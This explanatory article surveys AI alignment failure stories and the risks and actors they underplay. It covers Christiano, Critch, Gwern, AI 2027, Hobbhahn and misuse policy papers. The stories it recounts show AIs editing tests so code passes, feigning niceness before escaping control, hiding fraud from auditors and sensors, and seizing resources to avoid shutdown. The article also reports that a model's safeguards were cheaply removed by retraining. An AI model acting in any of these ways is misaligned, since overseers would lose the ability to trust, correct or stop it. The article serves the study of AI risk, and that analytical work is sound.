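# Risks and actors that AI alignment failure stories rarely depicted

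## What is an AI alignment failure story?

An AI alignment failure story is a concrete fictional account of how artificial intelligence that does not do what people want leads to a bad outcome. It is meant to inform rather than entertain. AI safety researchers have written many of these stories since about 2019, and in most of the famous ones AI systems end up in control of the world. Researchers can use the stories to check whether an abstract worry makes sense as a sequence of events. Readers can also come to treat them as a guide to the danger, so what the writers left out matters.

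### The basic terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a coding assistant to fix a faulty program, and the assistant might instead edit the tests so that the program passes. It could do this without malice, because its training rewarded passing tests and editing them was one way to pass.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes. For example, a government that runs its army, police and tax offices on AI might find that the systems ignore ministers' orders and that nobody can replace them. The coding assistant is misaligned but only a nuisance. Most alignment failure stories are attempts to explain how misaligned systems like the assistant could lead to a takeover.

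How quickly that might happen is called takeoff speed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory's system might start improving itself on Friday and surpass every human expert by Monday. In a slow one, AI might move into bookkeeping, then management, then research, over many years and in full view.

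Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense could be the fastest economic change in history, and Bostrom might well have called it moderate. A writer can reasonably ignore parliaments, rival companies and criminals if takeoff happens over a weekend, but has to say what all of them were doing if it takes ten years.

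### Between fiction and argument

Many novels and films feature rebellious machines. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), a catalogue of such works, separates three kinds: mainstream entertainment, works written to understand the future of AI, and the group's own "vignettes", which are short draft histories of the future. The group invites criticism of the vignettes, especially where they are unrealistic. In practice, they differ from science fiction because a reader's objection that some step would never happen is a reason to change the plot.

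LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, labels alignment failure stories *AI Risk Concrete Stories* and defines them as narratives of potential catastrophe involving advanced AI, often used to make abstract risks more tangible. Users apply the label loosely, for example to a newspaper item about a British prime minister's plans for policing AI. The forum's page on *Threat Models (AI)* has a stricter standard, which it credits to the researcher Rohin Shah. A threat model should ideally explain both how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) and how that AI then causes an existential catastrophe. An alignment failure story describes how events could unfold under such a model.

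The first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The second part tells a story in which an AI called Sable does so. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, that their case rests on the arguments and that the story illustrates it. They set the plot close to the present because that is easier to write, though they are unsure that anything like it would happen soon. Theirs is a conditional story, one that fixes some assumptions on purpose to show what would follow from them, without claiming that they are likely.

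Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A plot with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point in their *Resources for Part II*, where they say their scenario is not a prediction and warn against fixating on a single narrative. They argue that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome.

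Whether that answer is right affects how much a story's omissions matter. Leaving out a competent regulator hardly matters if nearly every path ends in extinction, but if some paths end with a government shutting a project down, or with a bad year followed by repairs, including one may change how the story ends.

The writers are mostly alignment researchers and forecasters, along with amateurs from the forums. For years they published mainly on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum (a smaller sister site for alignment researchers) and in the AI Impacts collection. In 2025 the stories reached a wider public through the Yudkowsky and Soares book and through dedicated websites. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is about a fictional company called OpenBrain and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger,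 rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, which distinguishes *AI 2027* from a conditional story.

The same team has since published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which is a plan for what they think should happen rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040.

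### The model case: "What failure looks like"

The older plot involves a single AI. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises it in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets steadily better at helping to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. Third, it secretly forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if necessary. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

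In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described the stereotype of AI failure as a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He thought failure would probably not look like that, and offered a two-part story instead.

In Part I, Christiano argues that goals are easier to achieve when progress is easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to measure reported crime and reported satisfaction than whether crime was prevented or people are living well. Machine learning gives measurable goals a further advantage, because a computer can search an enormous number of strategies for one that raises the score.

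In one AI alignment failure story, people hand more and more of society to systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Life improves for a while, but eventually improving the stand-ins no longer gives people what they care about. Companies keep profits up by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Law enforcement keeps complaints down by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. People notice, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses, which works until the whole arrangement is too complicated for people to repair by reasoning. After that, repairs also depend on trial and error towards some easily measured goal.

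Nobody can name the day things went wrong. Populist movements push for reform without much idea of what to reform. Some states "really put on the brakes" and rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree about whether the situation is bad, partly because people are getting richer. Humans gradually lose any real ability to steer their society, which Christiano calls going out with a whimper.

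Part II adds systems that seek influence. Christiano describes training as trying out vast numbers of ways of making decisions and keeping those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because scoring well is how a system gains influence. Trainers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish it from a system that wants what they want.

Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He sees reason to worry because many different goals make influence useful, while few match the intended goal. But training makes small changes to systems that already perform well, so a system might end up roughly right before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds this only partly reassuring, because once systems are that sophisticated, a slight increase in influence-seeking could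 improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and he expects it to be hard to remove, since giving more power to systems that seem nice rewards them for seeming nice.

At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off. People broadly understand the danger but cannot tell how large it is, and prevention is expensive. They may do little until there is a warning shot, a visible incident that alerts them to a larger danger before it arrives. But Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

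Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few of them to fail. Their failures create conditions that other systems never met in training, so those fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind a population of influence-seeking systems that humans probably cannot get rid of. Christiano calls this going out with a bang. He also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that neither it nor their emergency response has any effect.

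Christiano's story is closer to the older plot than it first looks. He concedes that with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something more like the caricature, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory. A reviewer of *What failure looks like* on LessWrong described Part II as the classic "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to, but spread piecemeal across society. The setting did change. Christiano's catastrophe happens in a world full of companies, voters, police forces and states, and he has to describe what each of them does, if only in a sentence.

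Another reviewer noted that the essay has few concrete details. It gives no dates, names no company and describes no government policy.

### The vignettes project

AI Impacts tried to make filling in such details a habit through its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which had five stated purposes. The organisers wanted to check that abstract views about AI had plausible concrete versions, including both extinction scenarios and supposedly safe ones. They hoped to develop better intuitions, notice recurring themes, and keep a collection that others could use. They also wanted to fill out the space of plausible scenarios "to decrease bias in thinking about the future", which suggests they already suspected that the stories in circulation were a skewed sample.

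The method was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, and keep revising until the objections died down. Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran a two-day online session using this method in June 2021. The announcement, Kokotajlo's *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), told participants that literary merit was unnecessary and that they could come just to criticise. It gave two sample criticisms. One was that a story needed more detail on why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. The other was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"

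That question directly addresses one of the suspected gaps, and the organisers gave it as an example of a typical question. At least one reader also contributed a story without the usual ending. In this vignette, posted under the announcement, AI-generated ideologies set off small civil wars and wreck scientific research. The technology that produced the ideologies is lost, and after many stagnant years people slowly become immune and the culture is ready for science again.

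AI Impacts acknowledged that the procedure had a weakness, because writers chose their scenarios with no systematic method for getting an unbiased selection. Comments can make a given story more realistic, but they can't supply stories that nobody thought to draft. If most participants start with a takeover in mind, most of the collection will be about takeovers, even if each story has been carefully criticised.

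Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that any single story also faces pressure to be believable. They say the real future will be full of messy, contingent details that readers would find hard to believe, so they chose a plot that was "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They would have liked to offer ten or a hundred stories but had room for only one.

These stories may therefore leave out or neglect five things. The first is people as culprits, both those who misuse AI by deliberately doing serious harm with it and those who use it for a power grab, gaining illegitimate control of a state or another powerful institution. The second is governments that do more than slow AI down or fall behind it. The third, which fits poorly into a plot that ends in catastrophe, is near-misses, incidents that could have become much worse but were stopped or ended on their own,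 and partial recoveries, in which people regain control after real damage and repair some of it. The fourth is failures short of catastrophe, which may seem too small to include even when many of them together could weaken a society. The fifth is the inner lives of AI systems, which may be shown only from the outside: their reasoning, motives, character and, if they have any, experience.

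## What did the best-known stories leave out?

The best-known alignment failure stories include more of the five supposedly missing elements than the criticism suggests, though often as minor parts of the plot. In three of seven famous stories, nobody deliberately uses AI to do harm. Governments try to steer AI in all seven, but they make little difference in five. Every story also includes failures short of catastrophe.

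### The stories and the coding rule

Two of the seven stories, Christiano's *What failure looks like* and the forecast *AI 2027*, are already familiar. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a society keeps repairing its automated economy until the machines disable the sensors that people rely on. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is a set of short stories in which competing companies or countries bring about human extinction and nobody is chiefly to blame. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for the Vignettes Workshop as a year-by-year history from 2022 to 2026. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes an AI that escapes from a company's experiment and takes over within about a month. Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) runs from the 2020s to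 the 2050s and leaves the final outcome open.

This is a hand-picked sample, and the coding is this reference's own reading. On LessWrong's list of 45 concrete risk stories and related posts, readers gave the entries by Gwern, Critch and Hobbhahn the second, third and sixth highest scores. The sample omits the top entry, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), and the story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It therefore represents the years before 2025 much better than the years since.

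A feature is central if the story would need substantial rewriting without it, either because later events depend on it or because the story spends much of its length on it. A feature is included in passing if it happens in the story but an editor could remove it by changing a few sentences. It is absent if it never happens in the story, even if the writer discusses it in a preface. One episode can count under several headings.

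Some columns have a further rule. A story counts in the first column only if a person deliberately uses AI to do serious harm or gain illegitimate power, so a company whose software learns to cheat by itself does not count. It counts in the second only if officials try to steer AI through a law, a treaty, a takeover of a project or an emergency response. It counts in the last only if it goes beyond giving an AI a goal and describes how the AI reasons, what motivates it or what it might feel.

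| Story | People who misuse AI or seize power | Governments that act | Near-misses and partial recoveries | Failures short of catastrophe | Inner lives of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Absent: automated companies steal, but nobody plans it | In passing: bans on abuses work for a while | In passing: people correct bad measures at first | Central: people lose control through them | In passing: systems weigh up when to stop cooperating |
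| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | In passing: drones that nobody can trace steal and extort | Central: rules and treaties keep people safe for a time | Central: each repair adds to the system that finally fails | Central: early frauds prompt the repairs | Absent: the machines have a goal and little else |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | Absent: nobody intends the outcome | In passing: regulators demand reports and fall behind | Absent: people never regain any control | In passing: automated news sites steer opinion | Absent: the systems' goals are opaque parameters |
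| *What 2026 looks like* | Central: states and campaigns spread AI propaganda | In passing: rules are patchy and weakly enforced | In passing: engineers fix obvious errors | Central: propaganda damages public debate | Central: chatbots talk about their feelings |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Absent: the human fraudsters do not use AI | In passing: a reporting rule and a national laboratory fail | In passing: an earlier incident led to the rule | In passing: earlier models misbehave without much harm | Central: the AI's reasoning drives the plot |
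| *The next decades might be wild* | Central: hackers, a virus-maker and police states | In passing: officials pass weak laws | Central: people contain one incident after another | Central: wrong drugs, bad credit ratings, scams | In passing: philosophers argue about sentience |
| *AI 2027* | In passing: one ending gives a small committee great power | Central: American and Chinese decisions shape the race | Central: in one ending, developers catch a misaligned AI | In passing: job losses and a protest | Central: long passages on what drives each model |

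Of the 30 marks given to the six stories from before 2025, 11 are "central", 13 are "in passing" and 6 are "absent". *AI 2027* has three marks of "central", two of "in passing" and none of "absent".

| Feature | Central, before 2025 | In passing, before 2025 | Absent, before 2025 | From 2025 on (*AI 2027* only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who misuse AI or seize power | 2 | 1 | 3 | In passing |
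| Governments that act | 1 | 5 | 0 | Central |
| Near-misses and partial recoveries | 2 | 3 | 1 | Central |
| Failures short of catastrophe | 4 | 2 | 0 | In passing |
| Inner lives of AI systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | Central |

One story cannot show a trend, so the last column says nothing about whether writers changed their habits in 2025.

The first row is the most debatable. Christiano's 2021 story leaves it unclear whether people send the drones. Critch's "flash war" is also hard to classify. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, each threatens the other with annihilation, and a malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone. The leaders are reckless, but they are trying to deter a war. Counting their recklessness as misuse would move Critch's entry from absent to central.

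### Human culprits who do not change the ending

Hobbhahn's story includes the most wrongdoing by people. In the 2020s, criminals use coding models to break into hospitals and banks. A hedge fund releases an AI on the stock market, where it runs smear campaigns and bets on the results, ruining a large pension fund. Authoritarian governments use fabricated recordings and documents to jail their opponents.

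In Hobbhahn's story, set in the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it in the name of democratising AI. Somebody then uses it to design a lethal pathogen and releases it at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die, and no major law follows. The outbreak ends only because the virus kills its hosts faster than it spreads. Hobbhahn adds that a slightly different virus could have killed up to two billion people.

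This misuse of AI kills people, but the story would reach much the same 2050 without the attack. Hobbhahn also includes a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 and several international conflicts, and writes that none of them meaningfully affects the course of AI because the economic incentives are too strong. By the 2050s humans have given up control, and their future depends on the AI systems' goals.

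In *What 2026 looks like*, people use AI to change what other people believe. Russia and other states produce propaganda cheaply with language models. American political campaigns train models on polling data to find content that pushes readers towards a chosen opinion. By 2026 most people stay within one of four large territories of the internet, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The American government and many others in the West are deadlocked because their politicians are products of the same environment.

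The propaganda was also one of the story's weaker predictions. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the later scenario, credits Kokotajlo with getting most things right but lists the rise in AI-generated propaganda among the misses. By then, Kokotajlo had written in a follow-up note that he was a bit less concerned about it, though he was not sure why. This is evidence against one kind of misuse on one timetable, and we can infer little from it about cyberattacks or engineered viruses.

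### Governments and repairs that work for a time

Christiano's 2021 story is the clearest exception to the criticism that the best-known stories left out governments and recoveries. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine.

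People respond sensibly. Regulators shut down the fraudulent fund, though some investors still lose a lot. Developers change the training to penalize a system heavily whenever a fraud comes to light later. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually discover. Developers also add cameras and satellites, and appoint more auditors to check the existing ones.

Governments do well too. Once drones can steal, kidnap and extort without anybody knowing who is responsible, new rules and surveillance make attacks traceable. Treaties prevent some of the worst offences between states. People can see that nobody is dying, so they can tell that these measures roughly work, but they cannot tell how because AI systems build and maintain them.

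This success leads to the catastrophe. Each repair trains the machines to ensure that nobody reports trouble, and they eventually do so by breaking into the sensors, seizing the data centres and stopping anyone who tries to intervene. The story includes regulators, but their success doesn't last.

Critch deals with the same objection by rewriting his plot. In his "production web", companies automate their management and engineering and trade mostly with one another, until people can no longer stop them. In the first version, governments lose track because the companies have abandoned ordinary currencies. In another, governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. Some people ask officials to shut the companies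 down, but the officials could do so only by fighting a civil war, and humanity dies out as it does in the first version.

In Gwern's story, researchers must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a day's computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. The limit was set because an earlier incident is thought to have needed more than 75,000, but the fatal run stays below the limit. Later, staff at a national laboratory get a message from their own AI to "push the big red button now". The managers have no authority to push it, so they run the analysis again, and hijacked drones destroy the machine before the analysis finishes.

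Hobbhahn's governments are weaker, but his characters contain many incidents. A medical AI threatens scientists and hacks a computing cluster, and its operators have to destroy the whole facility to switch it off. Another AI builds an army of robots, which take hostages and kill an entire police unit. After a month of negotiation, programmers find a backdoor and turn the AI off. The robots return to their old jobs the next day with their memories wiped. The humans seem to learn less from the incident than other manufacturers' AI systems, which take note of the backdoor.

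Of the seven stories, only *AI 2027* has different endings that depend on a political decision. In the other six, officials and engineers can only delay the outcome or change its details. Criticizing the stories for giving these people little influence seems fairer than saying the writers left them out.

### The defence that a story may fix its assumptions

Many of these stories are conditional, and their writers can reply that a story about one danger need not include the others. Christiano opens *Another (outer) alignment failure story* by saying that alignment in the story is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the three were independent, the probability of a world at least that extreme on all of them would be between 1 in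 1,000 and 1 in 125. They are not independent, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but he is clearly not predicting this world.

Assuming that society is competent is useful because readers then have to look at the technical problem instead of blaming the loss of control of AI on foolishness. Christiano also describes a story he doesn't tell, in which people yell at each other, AI systems steal from everyone, and civilisation collapses much earlier. He thinks such stories are likely and worth working out.

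Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spread his assumptions over several stories. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) describes a world that tries to avert a disaster and fails. *Success without dignity* sets that story beside two success stories, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and the other with a more sudden one. Both successes depend on a leading AI laboratory and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices. A reader who saw only the failure story might conclude that Karnofsky had no faith in institutions.

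A story's premise justifies an omission only if the omission follows from it. Gwern set out to imagine a very fast takeoff, which was a reason to leave out parliaments, since they can do little about an AI that takes over in a month. *What failure looks like* describes what happens if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Criminals with perfectly obedient AI are a different problem, so Christiano had a reason to leave them out.

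Hobbhahn's condition determines less of his story. He asked what the world would look like if the computing power for transformative AI became available around 2036. He also expected lawmakers to pass useless laws, but for reasons that don't depend on that date: AI companies lobby and pay a lot of tax, and regulators struggle to define AI.

Critch also leaves out culprits because he thinks the outcome barely depends on them. He compares his stories to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, competition pushes companies to automate no matter which goes first, or whether managers lose their jobs before engineers do. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process.

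The claim that real actors could not change the production web's ending is about the world, so it can be wrong even if the story is conditional. A government that broke up the largest companies, or a dictator who seized them, might lead the whole group to a different outcome. Critch partly accepts this, since he says that redirecting a group is sometimes easier than redirecting one member. His four versions of the production web show that he can write the same ending with different actors, but not that real actors would be unable to change it.

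### Leaving misuse out by definition

A writer's choice of scope can also exclude misuse before any story is written. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) is limited by its title to takeovers by AI, so it leaves out a general who stages a coup with obedient AI. Critch chose to write about human extinction that no single human or machine causes, which rules out a lone terrorist. Shah's standard for a threat model requires an existential catastrophe, which excludes near-misses and harm that is later repaired.

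Such limits are reasonable in a study of one danger, but they mislead readers who take the list to cover everything that could go wrong. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) has a wider scope. It starts with catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause a national or global catastrophe. The writer is also particularly concerned about concentration of power, and would consider a future under a small group of unelected humans bad even if everybody were materially well off.

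Someone who worries only about AI takeover may favor keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few careful companies. A list of risks that omits power grabs would make that policy look safer than it is. The 2026 survey warns against restricting access to "the blessed few" and against reducing competition between AI providers, because both could concentrate power. It accepts narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks.

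LessWrong's own label is broad enough to include misuse, and it covers the malicious-use chapter of a series called *Catastrophic Risks from AI*. That chapter had 38 points, while Clymer's takeover story had 432. The gap probably has more to do with format than with readers' interest in misuse, because the introduction to the same series had 40 points and the chapter on organisational risks had 23.

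### When readers take a condition for a forecast

The defence that these stories are not predictions works best for Christiano's 2021 story. He makes this clear in the first paragraph, where he states his assumptions and in which direction each differs from what he expects, and he ends with a list of ways to vary the story.

Kokotajlo wanted *What 2026 looks like* to be the most realistic history he could manage. He complained that most writers choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote 2022 first, assumed that it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. He stopped at 2026 because he found the next part difficult and confusing to write. His unfinished draft of 2027 contained an AI takeover.

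Kokotajlo later worried that many readers had missed this. He thought people who expected advanced AI to take more than 20 years found the story about right without noticing that its events implied a takeover almost immediately. If he is correct, readers could also easily overlook an assumption stated in a preface.

Commentators also judged the story as a forecast. *Introducing AI 2027* checks it against events, noting for example that AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as the story predicted. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* has Kokotajlo evaluate the story himself, and describes *AI 2027* as a "narrative prediction". It is fair to treat both works as forecasts. The *AI 2027* team call their scenario a "best guess" in the website's summary, which the forum user Manuel reposted. When a best guess gives misuse a small part,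 readers can reasonably infer that its writers thought misuse would matter less.

Hobbhahn's story began as a conditional exercise, and he had low confidence in its details. But by April 2023 he was revising it like a forecast, so it is understandable if readers treat it as one too. He thought its dates were too late and that many events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030. In a later review, he still expected major misuse of powerful AI, among other things.

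Even a perfect preface covers only one story. A hundred writers could each reasonably assume that alignment fails, and their readers would see a hundred alignment failures and no coups. Comments on drafts have the same limit, as they did in the vignettes project. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, AI systems assigned to make money find security holes and steal from bank accounts. One commenter objected that developers would more naturally build a system that takes in information about companies and returns predictions. That objection might improve the scene, but the story would still not include a person who tells the AI to steal.

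## Why did people who misuse AI play so small a part?

People who misuse AI probably play a small part in the best-known stories because the writers were trying to explain how machines could take over. Readers needed that explained, but they could easily believe that a terrorist would use a powerful tool. Stories about misuse did exist, mostly in policy papers.

### Obedient AI and harmful users

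*Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on AI safety and security, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. If a thief tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers, a misaligned agent might pursue some aim of its own instead, but an obedient one would attempt the break-in. Making AI more obedient therefore makes the thief more dangerous, unless the developer also trains the AI to refuse such requests.

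How much harm the thief can do depends on the thief's access to the AI, what the AI adds to the thief's own abilities, and how well the bank can defend itself.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user. But once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are on the internet, nobody can recall them, and the model's safeguards may be cheap to remove. Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

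An AI's help matters only if it goes beyond what a person could already find in a library or online. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that reviews in 2024 found no meaningful increase in bioweapon risk from AI over existing sources of information. Those reviews covered much weaker models than those available in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could in effect make everyone a PhD virologist, according to the forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*.

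AI also changes which attacks are practical. A fraudster used to have to choose between sending one clumsy email to a million people and spending days on a convincing letter to one of them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to weaken this trade-off, because software could research each victim and write each letter, perhaps in a language the fraudster didn't speak. They also thought distance could make people more willing to attack, since someone who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be there or look at the victim.

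Defenders get the same technology as attackers, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more in cybersecurity. Fixing bugs will become cheap, and a small hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI agents watch its network all night. Attackers may adopt the tools sooner, though. The essay is less confident about biological weapons. An attacker still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without getting caught, but missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle for these weapons than for any other weapon of mass destruction. Models that refuse to help can give defenders time to develop better vaccines, detect outbreaks earlier and set up checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

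### The arithmetic of many actors

A disaster can become likely when many people have the means to cause one, even if each is very unlikely to do so. If each of N people independently has a yearly chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 people with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent each, that is about 63 per cent.

For small p, the result depends almost entirely on N times p, which here equals 1. A hundred people with a 1 per cent chance each therefore also give about 63 per cent. The police would want to know which case they face, because they could watch a hundred dangerous people but not 10,000 nearly harmless ones.

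*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so AI assistants that multiplied the number would multiply the risk. This is roughly right while the expected number of engineered pandemics, which is the number of capable people times the chance that each causes one, is far below 1. The argument also assumes that the newcomers are as dangerous as the experts. They might be more dangerous, since a trained virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who may notice something odd, or less dangerous, since they might give up after the first failed experiment.

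The physician John Sotos used the same formula to forecast how long a civilisation would last. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017), the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(N × p). *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos 2021) gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The median survival time is then 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 biologists.

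If one superintelligence is added to the 3,000 biologists, with the same yearly chance of ending civilisation as each of them, the median time until civilisation ends shortens by 28 days. Even if the superintelligence's chance were 5 per cent a year, it would add only as much risk as 50,000 more biologists. Sotos concludes that people with specialised software are the more urgent danger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 5 per cent. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence to take over almost at once might say 99 per cent, which would make one AI equivalent to about 4.6 million biologists. The human numbers are also guesses. As a stand-in for N, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, but nobody has yet described the civilisation-ending technique they are supposed to exploit. Nobody has measured p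 either. Goldstein and Sastry, in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misjudge how likely it is.

The formula also holds only if people act independently, but in practice the same events affect many of them. A leaked model could make thousands of people more capable on the same day. A vaccine could protect against all of them, and one attack could inspire others.

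For example, suppose there is an even chance that a new defence works perfectly. If it works, p is zero for all 10,000 people, and if it fails, p is 0.02 per cent for each. The average p is still 0.01 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 to 43 per cent. The expected number of disasters is still one a year overall, but it is two if the defence fails, and a health service that could cope with one outbreak might not cope with two. Letting p vary around its average makes survival less likely if the people differ from one another, but not if an unknown shared cause raises or lowers p for everyone, though Sotos writes that it always would.

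### Misuse stories in policy papers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors, including Amodei, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They illustrated the danger with four short scenarios.

In one scenario, criminals steal the password to a security robot after an administrator who likes model trains opens a brochure they tailored to that hobby. In another, criminals use AI to find software flaws, and tens of millions of people each pay a €300 ransom to recover their data. Defenders stop the epidemic with a countermeasure that ruins millions more devices. In a third, an assassin uses a cleaning robot to kill a finance minister, and investigators trace the robot to a shop where the buyer paid cash. In a fourth, a man angry about unpunished attacks plans a protest, and a police officer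 takes him away because a prediction system has flagged him as a threat.

None of these stories comes close to human extinction. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out accidents and races between well-meaning competitors. They dealt with intended harm and described AI safety as a neighbouring field that dealt with unintended harm. This division of labour probably explains much of the gap in the takeover stories, because in 2018 the stories about criminals using AI were in a security report.

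Hendrycks and colleagues covered misuse and alignment failure together in 2023. In their bioterrorism story, a company shares a biological AI model with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus now succeeds, and millions of people die. Readers never learn whether anyone contains the outbreak.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote a war story much like Andrew Critch's "flash war", in which military leaders let AI systems retaliate by themselves and a false alarm starts a war. They explain that leaders might knowingly accept such a danger because a 10 per cent chance of human extinction could look better to them than a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. As in Critch's version, nobody intends the war, so this is only partly a misuse story.

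*TASRA*, a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, comes closest to saying outright why a writer would skip misuse. It sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible and whether they meant it. The abstract promises stories about the various types of risk, including deliberate misuse. The paper has seven stories, including one about an email assistant that makes people distrust each other, but the AI's creator doesn't set out to do harm in any of them. The section on criminals says it isn't difficult to imagine AI in the wrong hands, "so no stories will be provided in this section". It mentions delivery drones that could carry explosives, then discusses how to scramble a program so that nobody can remove its safety check. The section on states at war has no story either.

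Their reason makes sense if a story is meant to show that a strange-sounding danger is possible, since few readers doubt that criminals exist. But it is much harder to guess how an attack would unfold after the first day, and a story can help with that. In the 2018 ransomware scenario, for example, the most surprising step is the damage the countermeasure does.

### How the Center on Long-Term Risk sorts the cases

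The 2021 paper *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, which Samuel Martin helped write, excluded misuse by definition. Martin (2024) covers misuse in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. The report defines misuse risks as existential risks that come from human decisions about powerful AI, as opposed to AI acting against its operators. This includes reckless deployment as well as deliberately doing serious harm.

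Martin sorts the cases by how they end. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, as the report acknowledges.

| Category | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI makes a great war more likely or more destructive | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarianism | A dystopian order takes over and becomes permanent | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Society becomes fragile, or small groups get devastating weapons | High | Low to moderate |
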